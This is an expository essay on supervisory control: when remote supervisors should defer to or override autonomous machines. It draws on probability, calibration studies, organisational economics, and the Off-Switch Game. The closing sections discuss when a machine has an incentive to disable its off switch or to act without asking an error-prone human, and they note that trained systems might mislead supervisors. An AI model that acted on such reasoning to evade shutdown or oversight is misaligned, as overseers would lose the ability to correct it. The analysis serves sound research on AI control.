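# When supervisors should defer to autonomous systems with better local information

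## A distant supervisor and a better-placed system

In supervisory control, a person oversees a machine, usually from a distance, while the machine senses its surroundings and acts on them by itself for a while. Engineers use it under the sea, in the air, on roads and in space, wherever a person cannot safely go or cannot react quickly enough. The person can still step in, but it is hard to know when to do so because the machine often has better information about its immediate surroundings.

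In a hypothetical case, an engineer on a ship is watching a robot arm remove a nut from a pipe flange on the seabed. The water is cloudy, but the nut looks free on her screen, and she expects the arm to lift it away. However, the arm's force sensor measured high resistance throughout a tug on the nut, so the arm's program treats the nut as still threaded and is about to give it another half turn. If the nut is loose and has merely snagged, the extra turn wastes time, and the arm may keep turning it. If the nut is still threaded and she orders the arm to pull, she may tear the fitting. She has to decide whether to press a button that stops the arm.

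The engineer is the *supervisor*, the person who oversees a task from a distance and can instruct, approve or override whoever carries it out. The arm, with its sensors and program, is the *local system*, the machine at the scene that senses the situation directly and can act on it. The force reading is *local information*, which is available to an observer at the scene at that moment but reaches the supervisor late, in part or not at all. The supervisor may also have information that the arm lacks, called the *wider picture*, such as that a second vehicle is about to cross the site or that the pipeline's owner has called off the job.

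If she would have pulled but lets the half turn go ahead, she practises *deference*, which means accepting a local judgement that differs from her own or that she cannot check. Approving a decision that she can check and agrees with is not deference. In an *override*, she replaces the local decision with her own. Under *delegated control*, she would have set a goal and limits beforehand, such as removing the nut without pulling above a certain force, and the arm would have decided how to act within them.

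It helps to distinguish authority, responsibility and capability. Authority is the right to decide, responsibility is the duty to answer for the result, and capability is the power to carry the decision out. The engineer has the authority to drive the arm by hand, but with a poor picture she may lack the capability to finish the job that way. The arm is strong enough to wrench the flange loose but has no authority to do so. If the flange breaks, the engineer and her employer will have to answer for it. Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, a paper on commanding unmanned military vehicles, uses this separation to define the supervisor's job. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility and matching authority, while the subordinate receives a window of control within which it may act. Miller adds that supervisors must know what their subordinates can and cannot do, and must give closer instructions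 where they doubt a subordinate's ability.

### Wrong override and wrong deference

A supervisor who disagrees with the local system can make a *wrong override*, overruling a local judgement that was right, or a *wrong deference*, accepting one that was wrong. Neither being stricter nor being more trusting eliminates both errors.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the engineer and the arm disagree 100 times, and the arm is right in 60 of them. In 30 cases the arm looks plainly mistaken to her, and it is mistaken in 24. In another 30 she is unsure, and it is mistaken in 12. In the remaining 40 she has only a faint doubt, and it is mistaken in 4. If she overrides only the plain cases, she wrongly overrides the arm 6 times and wrongly defers to it 16 times. After a bad incident, she might start overriding when she is unsure as well. She would then wrongly defer only 4 times but wrongly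 override 24 times. If she overrode the arm every time, she would never wrongly defer, but she would wrongly override it 60 times.

Each group of cases mixes good local judgements with bad ones, so changing the point at which the supervisor steps in reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, she needs something that helps her sort the cases better, such as a second camera, the force reading on her own screen, or a record of the conditions in which the arm has failed before. The policy with fewer errors is not always better. The first policy produces 22 errors and the second 28, but the second is better if a wrong deference wrecks the pipe and a wrong override wastes ten minutes.

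Wrong deference is also easier to notice than a wrong override, because the resulting failure tends to be visible. If a supervisor wrongly overrides the local system, its plan never runs, and nobody learns that it would have worked unless her own plan fails badly. Organisations are therefore likely to remember wrong deference better than wrong overrides, and to drift towards intervening too much.

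### Sheridan's supervisory control and three working agreements

Much of this thinking began with undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and manipulators at different degrees of automation. Direct remote control was clumsy, especially with delays and murky water, and engineers could not yet build fully autonomous robots. Sheridan described supervisory control as a middle course, in which a device with sensors, actuators and a computer can decide and act alone for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors it from afar and occasionally drives it directly or reprograms it. The person's job is therefore to plan, give orders, watch and adjust, and sometimes intervene.

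Sheridan also distinguished sharing control from trading it. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when the computer takes over the whole task until the person takes it back. Deference matters most after a trade, because the supervisor then knows the work mainly through displays showing how it is going.

Her options in a disagreement at that point depend on what was decided earlier. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reproduces the ten-level scale that grew out of Sheridan's work. It runs from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human, and Cummings reads it mainly as a scale of who has final authority. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, proposed seven grades of authority. The three *working agreements* that matter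 most for deference are in the middle of both scales. A working agreement is a rule, set beforehand, for how far the system may go before the supervisor has spoken.

| Working agreement | What the local system does | Effect of the supervisor's silence | Level in Cummings | Grade in Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act and report | Acts, then informs the supervisor | None: the action has already happened | 7 | Inform |
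| Act unless vetoed | Announces an action and proceeds unless stopped | The action goes ahead | 6 | Override |
| Offer options | Proposes one or more courses and waits | Nothing happens | 2 to 5 | Recommend or Approval |

Silence has its own column because links fail and supervisors have other things to do. A veto is also useless if the system doesn't wait long enough to receive it. If a message takes *d* seconds each way and the supervisor needs *t* seconds to understand the situation and decide, the system must wait at least 2*d* + *t* seconds before acting. With a delay of 5 seconds each way and 20 seconds of thought, it must wait at least 30 seconds. A system that waits only 15 is in practice acting and reporting, even if its manual says the supervisor has a veto. A longer wait leaves the machine idle, which may itself be dangerous. Miller concedes that an intervention may come too late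 or destabilise the system, and that this may rule out the override grade for some systems.

When the machine offers options, the supervisor keeps the final decision but relies on the machine to choose what belongs on the list. If the best course is missing, she may never think of it. The agreements can also vary within one job. In Miller's example of an unmanned aircraft sent to photograph a target, the aircraft might need approval to take off, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only recommend how to take the picture.

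### Fitts's principle: decide where the information is

The idea that the better-placed party should decide is older than supervisory control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) advised the American board planning the country's future air traffic system. They wrote that, other things being equal, the best-informed person is the best person to make a decision, and that decisions should be made near the source of the basic information to keep communication links short. Pilots should make the on-the-spot decisions about flying and navigation because they have direct access to their altitude, the state of the aircraft, icing and remaining fuel. Controllers on the ground should plan and coordinate the flow of traffic because they know the weather, traffic and schedules over a wide area.

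The advice assigns each kind of decision to whoever has the information needed to make it, without ranking either the pilot or the controller above the other. In the case of the nut, the arm would decide whether the thread has let go, and the engineer would decide whether the job should continue.

The person nearest the action is not always the best informed, as an example in the same report shows. A pilot landing on instruments is very busy. A radar operator on the ground can follow the aircraft's position in azimuth and elevation and tell the pilot which heading and rate of descent to fly. Part of the decision moves out of the cockpit because the radar supplies the position and because the pilot has too much to do. Fitts and colleagues add a second principle, that associated workers should share the load fairly.

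They acknowledged that very little research existed on how to divide responsibility between air and ground, and they recommended that planners rely on expert advice. The principle is therefore the considered judgement of ten experienced psychologists, not an experimental result. Most people know the report for its list of what humans do better than machines and what machines do better than humans. As de Winter and Dodou (2011) recount in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, critics have long objected that such a list fixes the division of labour permanently, when the same task may suit the person at one moment and the machine at the next. The principle about decisions is less open to that objection because it gives the decision to whoever is best informed at the time. If mud covers the arm's sensor, the best-informed party changes, and the decision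 should pass to the new one.

Fitts and colleagues also doubted that people make good monitors. They become bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity, and a controller cannot make good decisions in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. This matters for any plan that relies on a supervisor to catch the machine's mistakes. An engineer who looks up only when an alarm sounds may have the authority to override the system but, for the first minute, hardly any understanding of the wider situation.

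### Why instructions are never complete

A supervisor cannot avoid disagreements by telling the local system exactly what to do, as Miller (2014) explains in *Trust and Delegation*. Instructions that covered every contingency would amount to a program, and its writer would have to foresee all the interactions and failures. This would require the effort that delegation is meant to save. The supervisor must therefore give the subordinate some authority, which makes it possible that the subordinate will do something the supervisor did not expect.

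Miller uses an example from American football. In a "Hail Mary", several players run far downfield and the quarterback throws one of them a long pass. The play's name conveys a goal and a rough method, but the players can carry it out by running, dodging and blocking in many different ways. A running play that gained the same ground would not count as a Hail Mary, though a quarterback who could not get the pass away might sensibly try running instead. The captain does not have to tell players not to shoot their opponents, because the team interprets instructions using a shared "backplane", Miller's term for its rules, priorities and conventions.

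A supervisor can still guide the decisions she delegates. In Miller's scheme she can set a goal, specify all or part of a plan, forbid certain actions or states, require others, or state a policy, which ranks outcomes for situations nobody has foreseen. The engineer could ask for the nut to be put in the box, forbid any pull above a set force, and say that an undamaged flange matters more than a quick job. If the subordinate cannot meet a goal, follow a plan or stay within a limit, it has a duty to report this. Miller's group built several of these methods into Playbook, an interface for commanding unmanned vehicles. Economists have modelled the choice of what to delegate as a bargain between a better-informed agent and a principal with somewhat different aims.

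Miller treats delegation as a kind of contract in which the supervisor in effect promises, "perform within the space I have delegated to you and I won't blame you". If the arm's half turn lies inside the limits the engineer set, her disagreement is a weak reason to stop it, because she knowingly handed over that choice. She has a much stronger reason if the arm is leaving those limits, or if she has learned something that would have led her to set them differently.

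### When the better-placed party is a machine

The argument so far also applies when the party at the scene is a person. Cummings notes that when an airliner lost all engine power over New York in 2009, the captain had to decide whether to ditch in the Hudson River or try for a nearby airport. An astronaut working outside a spacecraft can feel whether a bolt is turning, while mission control knows how the repair fits into the rest of the flight. Miller leaves open whether the human is the supervisor or the subordinate.

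When the subordinate is a machine, however, designers have to build the backplane in. Some of it exists already. An unmanned aircraft may return to a set point when it loses its control signal, and Miller proposes that the system should warn the supervising pilot before starting any task that would run the fuel down to the minimum for getting home. These are only parts of what a human pilot does without being asked. Cummings points to a related limit in optimisation algorithms, which consider only the quantifiable variables that designers thought critical. The seabed arm may therefore have excellent information about force and none about a leak that a diver would notice at once. A supervisor can ask a diver what else looks odd, but can query the arm only about things its designers provided for.

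Machines also differ from human subordinates in motive. In 2014, Miller counted it an advantage of machines that, "to date at least", they never deliberately misled a supervisor into thinking they were following instructions while they pursued other ends. Miller was discussing automation whose priorities engineers had largely written down. The "to date" qualification matters more for systems that acquire their behaviour through training, because a supervisor cannot determine their priorities from the design and needs separate grounds for believing their reports.

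## Who is more likely to be right when they disagree

A driverless car has stopped in front of a lane that may be unsafe to enter, and a supervisor several miles away is watching the lane on video. The car's software classifies the lane as safe, but the supervisor thinks the car should stay where it is. This section assumes that the software is designed to pursue the same outcome she wants, since differing aims raise separate problems. Her decision then depends on which of them is more likely to be right, and simple probability gives a first answer.

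Suppose that "go" and "stop" are equally likely to be correct before anyone looks, and that the system's errors are independent of the supervisor's. The system is right with probability *p* and the supervisor with probability *q*. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the system is right is *p*(1 − *q*), and the probability that only the supervisor is right is (1 − *p*)*q*. When they disagree, the odds that the system is right are therefore *p*(1 − *q*) to (1 − *p*)*q*.

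If the system is right 95% of the time and the supervisor 80%, the odds that the system is right when they disagree are 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80, or 4.75 to 1. In 100 decisions, they would disagree 23 times, and the system would be right in 19 of them.

Dividing the system's odds of being right (19 to 1) by the supervisor's (4 to 1) gives the same odds. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) sets out the general rule, which Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. When independent experts of known accuracy vote on a yes-or-no question, the best procedure weights each vote by the logarithm of that expert's odds of being right. With two voters, the more accurate one always wins. If supervisors are each right 80% of the time, two who both object would still narrowly lose to the system, because 4 × 4 = 16 is less than 19, but three would win, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

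If the two answers are not equally likely beforehand, the supervisor multiplies the odds by the prior odds. If nine in ten such lanes are safe, and the car's answer is "stop" while hers is "go", the 4.75 to 1 odds in favour of stopping shrink to about 0.53 to 1, and "go" becomes the better answer. A supervisor can therefore be right to overrule a more accurate system when she knows a base rate that its software doesn't use. Berend and Kontorovich note that these prior odds are easy to estimate from data, and they regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption.

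### Why average accuracy misleads

Now suppose the lane runs through temporary roadworks, where the system is right only 70% of the time and the supervisor is still right 80% of the time. The odds that the system is right rather than the supervisor become 0.70 × 0.20 against 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.14 to 0.24, so she should override. She could not have learned this from the system's average accuracy. If roadworks made up 2% of its cases, it could be right 95.5% of the time everywhere else and still average 95%. She needs to know how accurate each party is on cases like the one in front of her.

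A detector's error rate can change with the conditions. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) studied a camera-based object detector that reports an object only if its confidence score reaches an adjustable threshold. They set the threshold on clear-day images so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, with the same threshold, it missed between 28% and 36%. Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back within 20%, but this requires recognising the condition, and the camera-only weather estimators they tried could not reliably identify fog. A supervisor with a weather report may therefore know the conditions when the car does not.

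*Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human–AI Hybrid Systems* (2023) describes a software manager trained to choose who should drive in each context. In a driving simulation, the manager repeatedly gave control to either a modelled human driver or an autonomous one, while conditions such as fog and darkness degraded the sensing of one, both or neither. It received a single reward at the end of each run, with penalties for collisions and for switching too often. The trained manager avoided collisions whenever at least one driver was able to, and in one comparison it prevented 26 avoidable collisions that occurred when a manager chose at random. The experiment supports choosing by context rather than always preferring people or machines. However, the researchers built the sensing failures into the simulation and assumed that both drivers were always ready to take over, but a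 remote supervisor often isn't ready.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far, the best choice has been the answer more likely to be right. That changes if entering an unsafe lane is much worse than waiting outside a safe one. Suppose wrongly going does 20 units of harm and wrongly stopping does 1. If the lane is safe with probability *P*, the expected harm is 20(1 − *P*) from going and *P* from stopping. Going is better only when *P* is above 20/21, or about 95%.

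The table gives *P* for every combination of answers, still assuming independent errors and equal prior chances.

| System's answer | Supervisor's answer | Chance that going is safe, ordinary street (system 95% accurate) | Chance that going is safe, roadworks (system 70% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | 98.7% | 90.3% |
| Go | Stop | 82.6% | 36.8% |
| Stop | Go | 17.4% | 63.2% |
| Stop | Stop | 1.3% | 9.7% |

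Only one figure in the table passes 95%, the one for an ordinary street when both answers are "go", and in that case the car should enter. If the supervisor disagrees with the system's "go" on an ordinary street, she should refuse it, even though the system is probably right. At roadworks she should accept the system's "stop", even though she is more likely to be right. She should therefore defer to its "stop" far more often than to its "go". At roadworks even a joint "go" is below 95%, unless she has other reasons to think the lane is safe. If three in four such lanes were safe to begin with, for example, the chance would rise to about 97% and the car could proceed.

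Taylor and colleagues propose the same rule for deciding which detections to keep. Their detector would treat a possible object as real if its probability were at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one miss. With λ at 20, the car would respond to anything with a probability of about 5% or more. Much of the planned testing has yet to be done, but in their baseline results, keeping the miss rate within 20% at night meant accepting between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, so many that a car braking for all of them would never move.

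Stopping can also be the more serious mistake. A car that halts on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that drives on through uncertain traffic. The supervisor has to weigh the harm each mistake would cause in the situation at hand, and the values of 20 and 1 may need to be swapped.

### When the supervisor's picture is old

The supervisor's 80% accuracy assumed that her video was current. Suppose instead that the video is 3 seconds old and that the scene changes at random, once every 10 seconds on average. The chance that nothing has changed in those 3 seconds is e^(−3/10), or about 74%. If she is right 80% of the time when the video is current and otherwise does no better than guessing, her accuracy is 0.74 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.50, or about 72%. When she and the system disagree on an ordinary street, the odds that the system is right rise from 4.75:1 to about 7.3:1.

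Assuming that the supervisor guesses when her information is out of date may overstate her accuracy. If every change reverses the right answer, as when a pedestrian steps into the lane and out again, old information can mislead her. Her accuracy then drops to about 66%, and the odds that the system is right when they disagree rise to 9.6 to 1.

At roadworks the supervisor starts out more accurate than the system, but delay can erase her advantage. Under the guessing assumption, her accuracy falls below the system's 70% once the picture is about 4 seconds old. The picture keeps ageing until her order takes effect, so with the 30-second veto described earlier she would be right only about 51% of the time.

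This applies only to facts that change quickly. A police closure or a burst water main lasts for hours, so a 3-second delay hardly affects what the supervisor knows about either.

### Shared errors and the value of another check

The system's and the supervisor's errors are not independent if the car's software and the supervisor's screen both rely on the same dirty camera. If the camera misleads both of them in 40 of 1,000 cases, and their overall accuracies stay at 95% and 80%, the system makes only 10 other mistakes and the supervisor makes 160. The shared fault cannot cause a disagreement, because it misleads both in the same way. If their other mistakes are independent, the odds that the system is right when they disagree rise to 19 to 1.

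The dirty camera does harm when the supervisor and the car agree. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 1.3% of the time. With the dirty camera, it is wrong 5% of the time, and the probability that a joint "go" is correct on an ordinary street falls just below the 20/21 needed to act on it. A supervisor who treats the car's agreement as independent confirmation counts some of the camera's evidence twice.

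*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a person and an AI system draw on a common pool of evidence. The person treats the system's recommendation as independent of what she already knows, a mistake the paper calls correlation neglect. If the overlap is small, the recommendation still helps her. If it is moderate, advice from a weak system makes her decisions worse. If it is large, combining the two is never best, and either she or the system should decide alone.

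*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) argues that human and system errors are most plausibly independent in easy cases, where human errors are rare and look like noise, and that independence can fail badly where both struggle with the same visual artefacts. A supervisor is more likely to be consulted about hard cases, so she should be slow to assume that her errors are independent of the system's.

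Asking another AI system to break the tie may add less than it seems to, because AI models can share the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. All 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions if their errors were independent, but this happened about once in 66 questions when the correlation was 0.5. None of these studies tested a vehicle's sensors, so the figures do not apply directly to them, but a vote among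 similar models is weak protection against a fault they share.

An independent check is worth more, and its value can be calculated. Amin and colleagues define the value of information as the fall in expected loss when someone uses a new signal as well as possible. In the ordinary street example, the car answers "go", the supervisor answers "stop", and the loss is 20 for wrongly going and 1 for stopping needlessly. Without further information, she keeps the car waiting, at an expected loss of 0.83. A second camera is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the others. If it shows a safe lane, the odds that the lane is safe rise to about 43 to 1 and the car can go. If it shows a blocked lane, the car stays. Using the camera cuts the expected loss to 0.43, so the check is worth about 0.40. If waiting for the second camera adds a loss greater than that, she should leave the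 car stopped and not ask.

A camera that was right only 70% of the time would not change the supervisor's decision. Even if it showed a safe lane, the chance that the lane was safe would be about 92%, and she would still keep the car where it was. The camera would have to be right at least 81% of the time to change her mind.

### How far to use the system's stated confidence

Many systems report their confidence in each answer, which the supervisor could in principle use to judge how reliable the system is in that case. A system is *calibrated* if its reported confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the car is calibrated, the supervisor can calculate its odds of being right directly from the confidence it reports. At 60% confidence, those odds would be 1.5 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the supervisor, so she should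 override the car on grounds of accuracy, whatever its average accuracy.

If a system's stated confidence is inflated, it will overstate the odds that the system is right when it disagrees with its supervisor. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested language models on question-answering and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Against a supervisor who is right 80% of the time, 98% accuracy would give the model odds of 12 to 1 of being right in a disagreement, while 82% gives it odds of only 1.1 to 1. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same tests, though it was mildly overconfident in the harder condition with buried evidence.

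Good calibration on one task does not guarantee it on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol almost perfectly calibrated at telling real portraits from generated ones, while some slightly older models were overconfident by up to 29 percentage points. But in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It gave itself an average chance of 62% and settled about 10%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, found two models better calibrated than its human tester, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

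Confidence also has to separate right answers from wrong ones, which a calibrated score may fail to do. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *VLAConf*, using robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their method scores how closely the robot's current state resembles successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task, then converts the score into a probability of success using a small set of runs with known outcomes. In simulation, a predictor that gave every run the average success rate had a smaller calibration error than their method, 0.017 against 0.062, but it did not distinguish runs that would fail from runs that would succeed. Their method ranked a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 88% of the time. On 151 runs with a physical arm, the average gap between confidence and actual success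 was about 10 percentage points. The gap was largest for folding a towel, which the robot managed half the time.

If a system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, supervisors can use its confidence to decide where to help. In simulation, Huang and colleagues briefly handed the 10% of runs with the highest estimated risk to an expert policy, and success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Handing over 9% of runs at random raised it only to 89.7%. They chose the riskiest runs after seeing each one in full, though, so a live system would probably do less well. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six language models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

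Confidence figures tend to be less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which is when a supervisor most needs help. In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues corrupted the sensor data of two driving detectors to imitate conditions such as heavy snow. The calibration error rose from 8.6% to 13.0% for the camera-based detector, and from 15.5% to 22.5% for the one based on lidar, which senses with laser pulses. Correcting the confidence figures with data from normal conditions cut the errors to about 3% and 2% in those conditions, but they rose to about 7% on corrupted data. The effect varies with the detector's design. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the calibration error of one type of detector rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, while detectors of another type stayed well calibrated throughout.

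It may therefore be better to wait before relying on a system's reported confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found in simulation that calibration improved sharply until a robot was about halfway through its task, then levelled off or worsened. Late in the task, the robot could be confident about its next movement after it had already failed beyond recovery. The researchers suggest letting a robot with low confidence continue while it is clear of anything breakable, then deciding, before it touches the object, whether to let it go on. A supervisor can likewise treat low confidence as a reason to look harder. She can adjust high confidence using the system's record in similar conditions, since without that record even a reported 98% is weak evidence that the system is right.

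### What a supervisor cannot know

The calculations have used exact figures that a real supervisor rarely has. She may be able to read the age of her picture from a timestamp, and her employer can decide how to weigh a collision against a delay, but the accuracies are harder to establish. If the system has met this kind of roadworks 10 times and been right 7 times, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so she can't tell whether it is better or worse than her 80%. Defining this kind of roadworks more narrowly makes the past cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. Berend and Kontorovich show that when accuracies are unknown, no single way of using such records is best for all possible true accuracies. There is a best rule only if she first assumes how likely the different accuracies are.

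The supervisor also can't safely judge the system by how often it agrees with her, which is how judges estimate an expert's competence in the model of *Towards Group Learning* (2022). If the system is right 95% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, they will agree in only 77% of cases. If she treated that 77% as the system's accuracy, she would conclude that it was slightly less accurate than she is, and would override it. Even a perfect system would agree with her only 80% of the time. She needs to compare the system's judgments with what was actually true, which is hard to learn after an override.

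The supervisor also cannot know how often she and the system are wrong on the same case without a record of cases in which each judged separately and someone later established the truth. She also cannot know how fast the scene is changing right now, because the changes that matter are the ones she has not yet seen.

She can still work out how accurate the system would have to be. If the costs are 20 and 1, the prior chances are equal and errors are independent, a supervisor who is right 80% of the time should be overruled by the system's "go" only if the system is right in at least 80 of 81 such cases, or 98.8%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 240 cases of the same kind without a mistake, and few systems will have encountered one awkward set of roadworks that often.

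## Deciding in advance who has authority

Even a supervisor with good estimates of accuracy and cost often has no time to use them in a disagreement. A car that must brake within a second cannot wait for her to weigh its record. Organisations therefore often decide beforehand who has the final say on each kind of decision, as in the working agreements described earlier. They also have to consider that a standing right to override changes how people and machines behave before any disagreement arises. It can affect how hard subordinates look for information, how frankly they report it and whether some machines leave their off switches working.

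### Local knowledge and the right to decide

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central economic planning, makes the classic case for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge. Much useful knowledge, he wrote, concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. These facts change quickly and disappear when combined into statistics, so a central planner cannot receive them in a usable form.

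Hayek accepted that the "man on the spot" knows too little about the rest of the economy, but argued that he can learn what he needs from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it costs more, not why. A supervisor can similarly send the local system a price instead of an order. If a storm is coming, the engineer might tell the seabed arm that each minute on site now costs three times as much, and let it choose between a slow, gentle turn and a quick one.

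*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and an agent each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. Some projects are disastrous, so a principal who has learned nothing will not pick one at random. If only the agent has learned anything, and their interests are close enough, the principal approves whatever the agent proposes. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal keeps formal authority. A supervisor who can veto an autonomous system's decisions but has only a blurred video to judge them by is in much the same position as this principal.

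In this model, keeping the right to overrule also discourages the agent from searching, because the agent benefits from its search only when the principal has not found an answer herself. If she is informed half the time, the agent gains half as much from searching as it would if she were never informed. Giving the agent formal authority restores its effort, but it may then choose projects that suit it better than they suit her. With a seabed arm, the manufacturer rather than the arm might make less effort, because engineers who expect the operator to deal with every awkward nut have less reason to pay for a better force sensor.

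### How far apart the aims can be

The last section assumed that the system and the supervisor pursue the same outcome. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Wouter Dessein (2002) asked whether a principal without local information should hand over a decision to an agent whose aims differ from hers, or ask the agent for advice and decide herself.

Suppose the right speed for a driverless car passing through roadworks is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50 km/h. We rescale this range so that 10 km/h is 0 and 50 km/h is 1. The car can observe the right speed, but its supervisor cannot. Her loss is the square of the gap between the car's speed and the right one. The car's software aims for a speed *b* above the right one, where *b* is 0.1, or 4 km/h.

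If she decides without information, her best choice is the middle speed, 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she delegates, the car always drives 0.1 too fast, and her loss is 0.1², or 0.010.

Asking for advice is less useful than it seems if she cannot verify the answer. If she believed every figure the car sent, software pursuing its own aim would report a speed 0.1 too high. She would learn to subtract 0.1, the software would add more, and the exact figures would no longer be informative. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information can still get through. With *b* at 0.1, the most informative arrangement has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and she responds with the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right speed is exactly 0.3, the car aims for 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by misreporting.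 Her average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, which is much lower than if she guessed but three times the loss from delegating.

She can also delegate within a limit. Because she knows the car tends to go too fast, she can forbid any speed above 1 − *b* and let it choose freely below that.

| Difference in aims, *b* | Decide uninformed | Decide after the best unverifiable advice | Delegate freely | Delegate with the best speed limit |
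|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (2 km/h) | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 (4 km/h) | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 (8 km/h) | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 (12 km/h) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Free delegation is worse than deciding uninformed once *b*² exceeds 1/12, or *b* exceeds about 0.29. That is also the supervisor's typical error when she guesses, so she should delegate only if the difference in aims is smaller than that error. If a good video let her judge the speed with a typical error of 0.05, her loss would be 0.0025, and she should keep the decision even when *b* is only 0.1. Capping the car's speed makes delegation more robust to a difference in aims. When *b* is 0.3, a cap of 38 km/h cuts the loss from 0.090 to 0.054, but to set the cap she has to know whether the car aims for a higher or lower speed than she does.

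In a firm, *b* usually reflects something the employee gains, such as the prestige of running a large project, but a car gains nothing by arriving early. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) attributes a machine's misaligned aims to the difficulty of specifying a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation. The car's *b* might come from a penalty for delay that its designers set too high, or from training on roads where driving faster did no harm.

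This origin makes some values of *b* easy to handle. Software that transmits the speed it has calculated does not distort its report to influence the supervisor, so she loses only time by asking. If engineers know that the car aims 4 km/h too high, they can subtract 4. Differences do more harm when nobody has measured them or when they appear only in certain situations. Suppose the aims match in nine cases out of ten and differ by 0.5 in the tenth. The average difference is only 0.05. A constant difference of that size would produce a loss of 0.0025, but the average loss here is 0.025, ten times as much.

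### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

In Dessein's model, a principal who delegates a decision gives up the right to overrule it. An off switch lets a supervisor delegate and still step in, but only if the machine leaves the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a machine that could disable its off switch would have a reason to leave it working. A machine that maximises a fixed objective has an incentive to disable the switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is turned off.

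In their game, a robot considers an action whose value to a human may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims only to produce as much value for her as possible, but it is unsure how much she values the action. She knows, although she could not have written down all her preferences beforehand.

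Suppose a robot estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its supervisor and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If the robot waits for her decision and she always decides correctly, she blocks the action in the bad cases and the expected value rises to 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, because her decision gives the robot information about what she wants.

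The result weakens when she makes mistakes. If she wrongly blocks 20% of good actions and wrongly allows 20% of bad ones, waiting is worth 5.6, still more than the 4 from acting without her. Once her error rate exceeds one in three, the robot does better by acting without her. And if the robot is certain that the action is good, any chance that she will wrongly stop it is a reason not to ask. For example, the researchers say that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

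They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting is *σ*²*s* − |*μ*|*c*, where *s* measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and *c* is the chance that she reverses the robot's best guess. The advantage therefore grows as the robot becomes less certain of the action's value and the human becomes better at telling good actions from bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) recast the problem as a game in which one player's move can reveal private information to the other.

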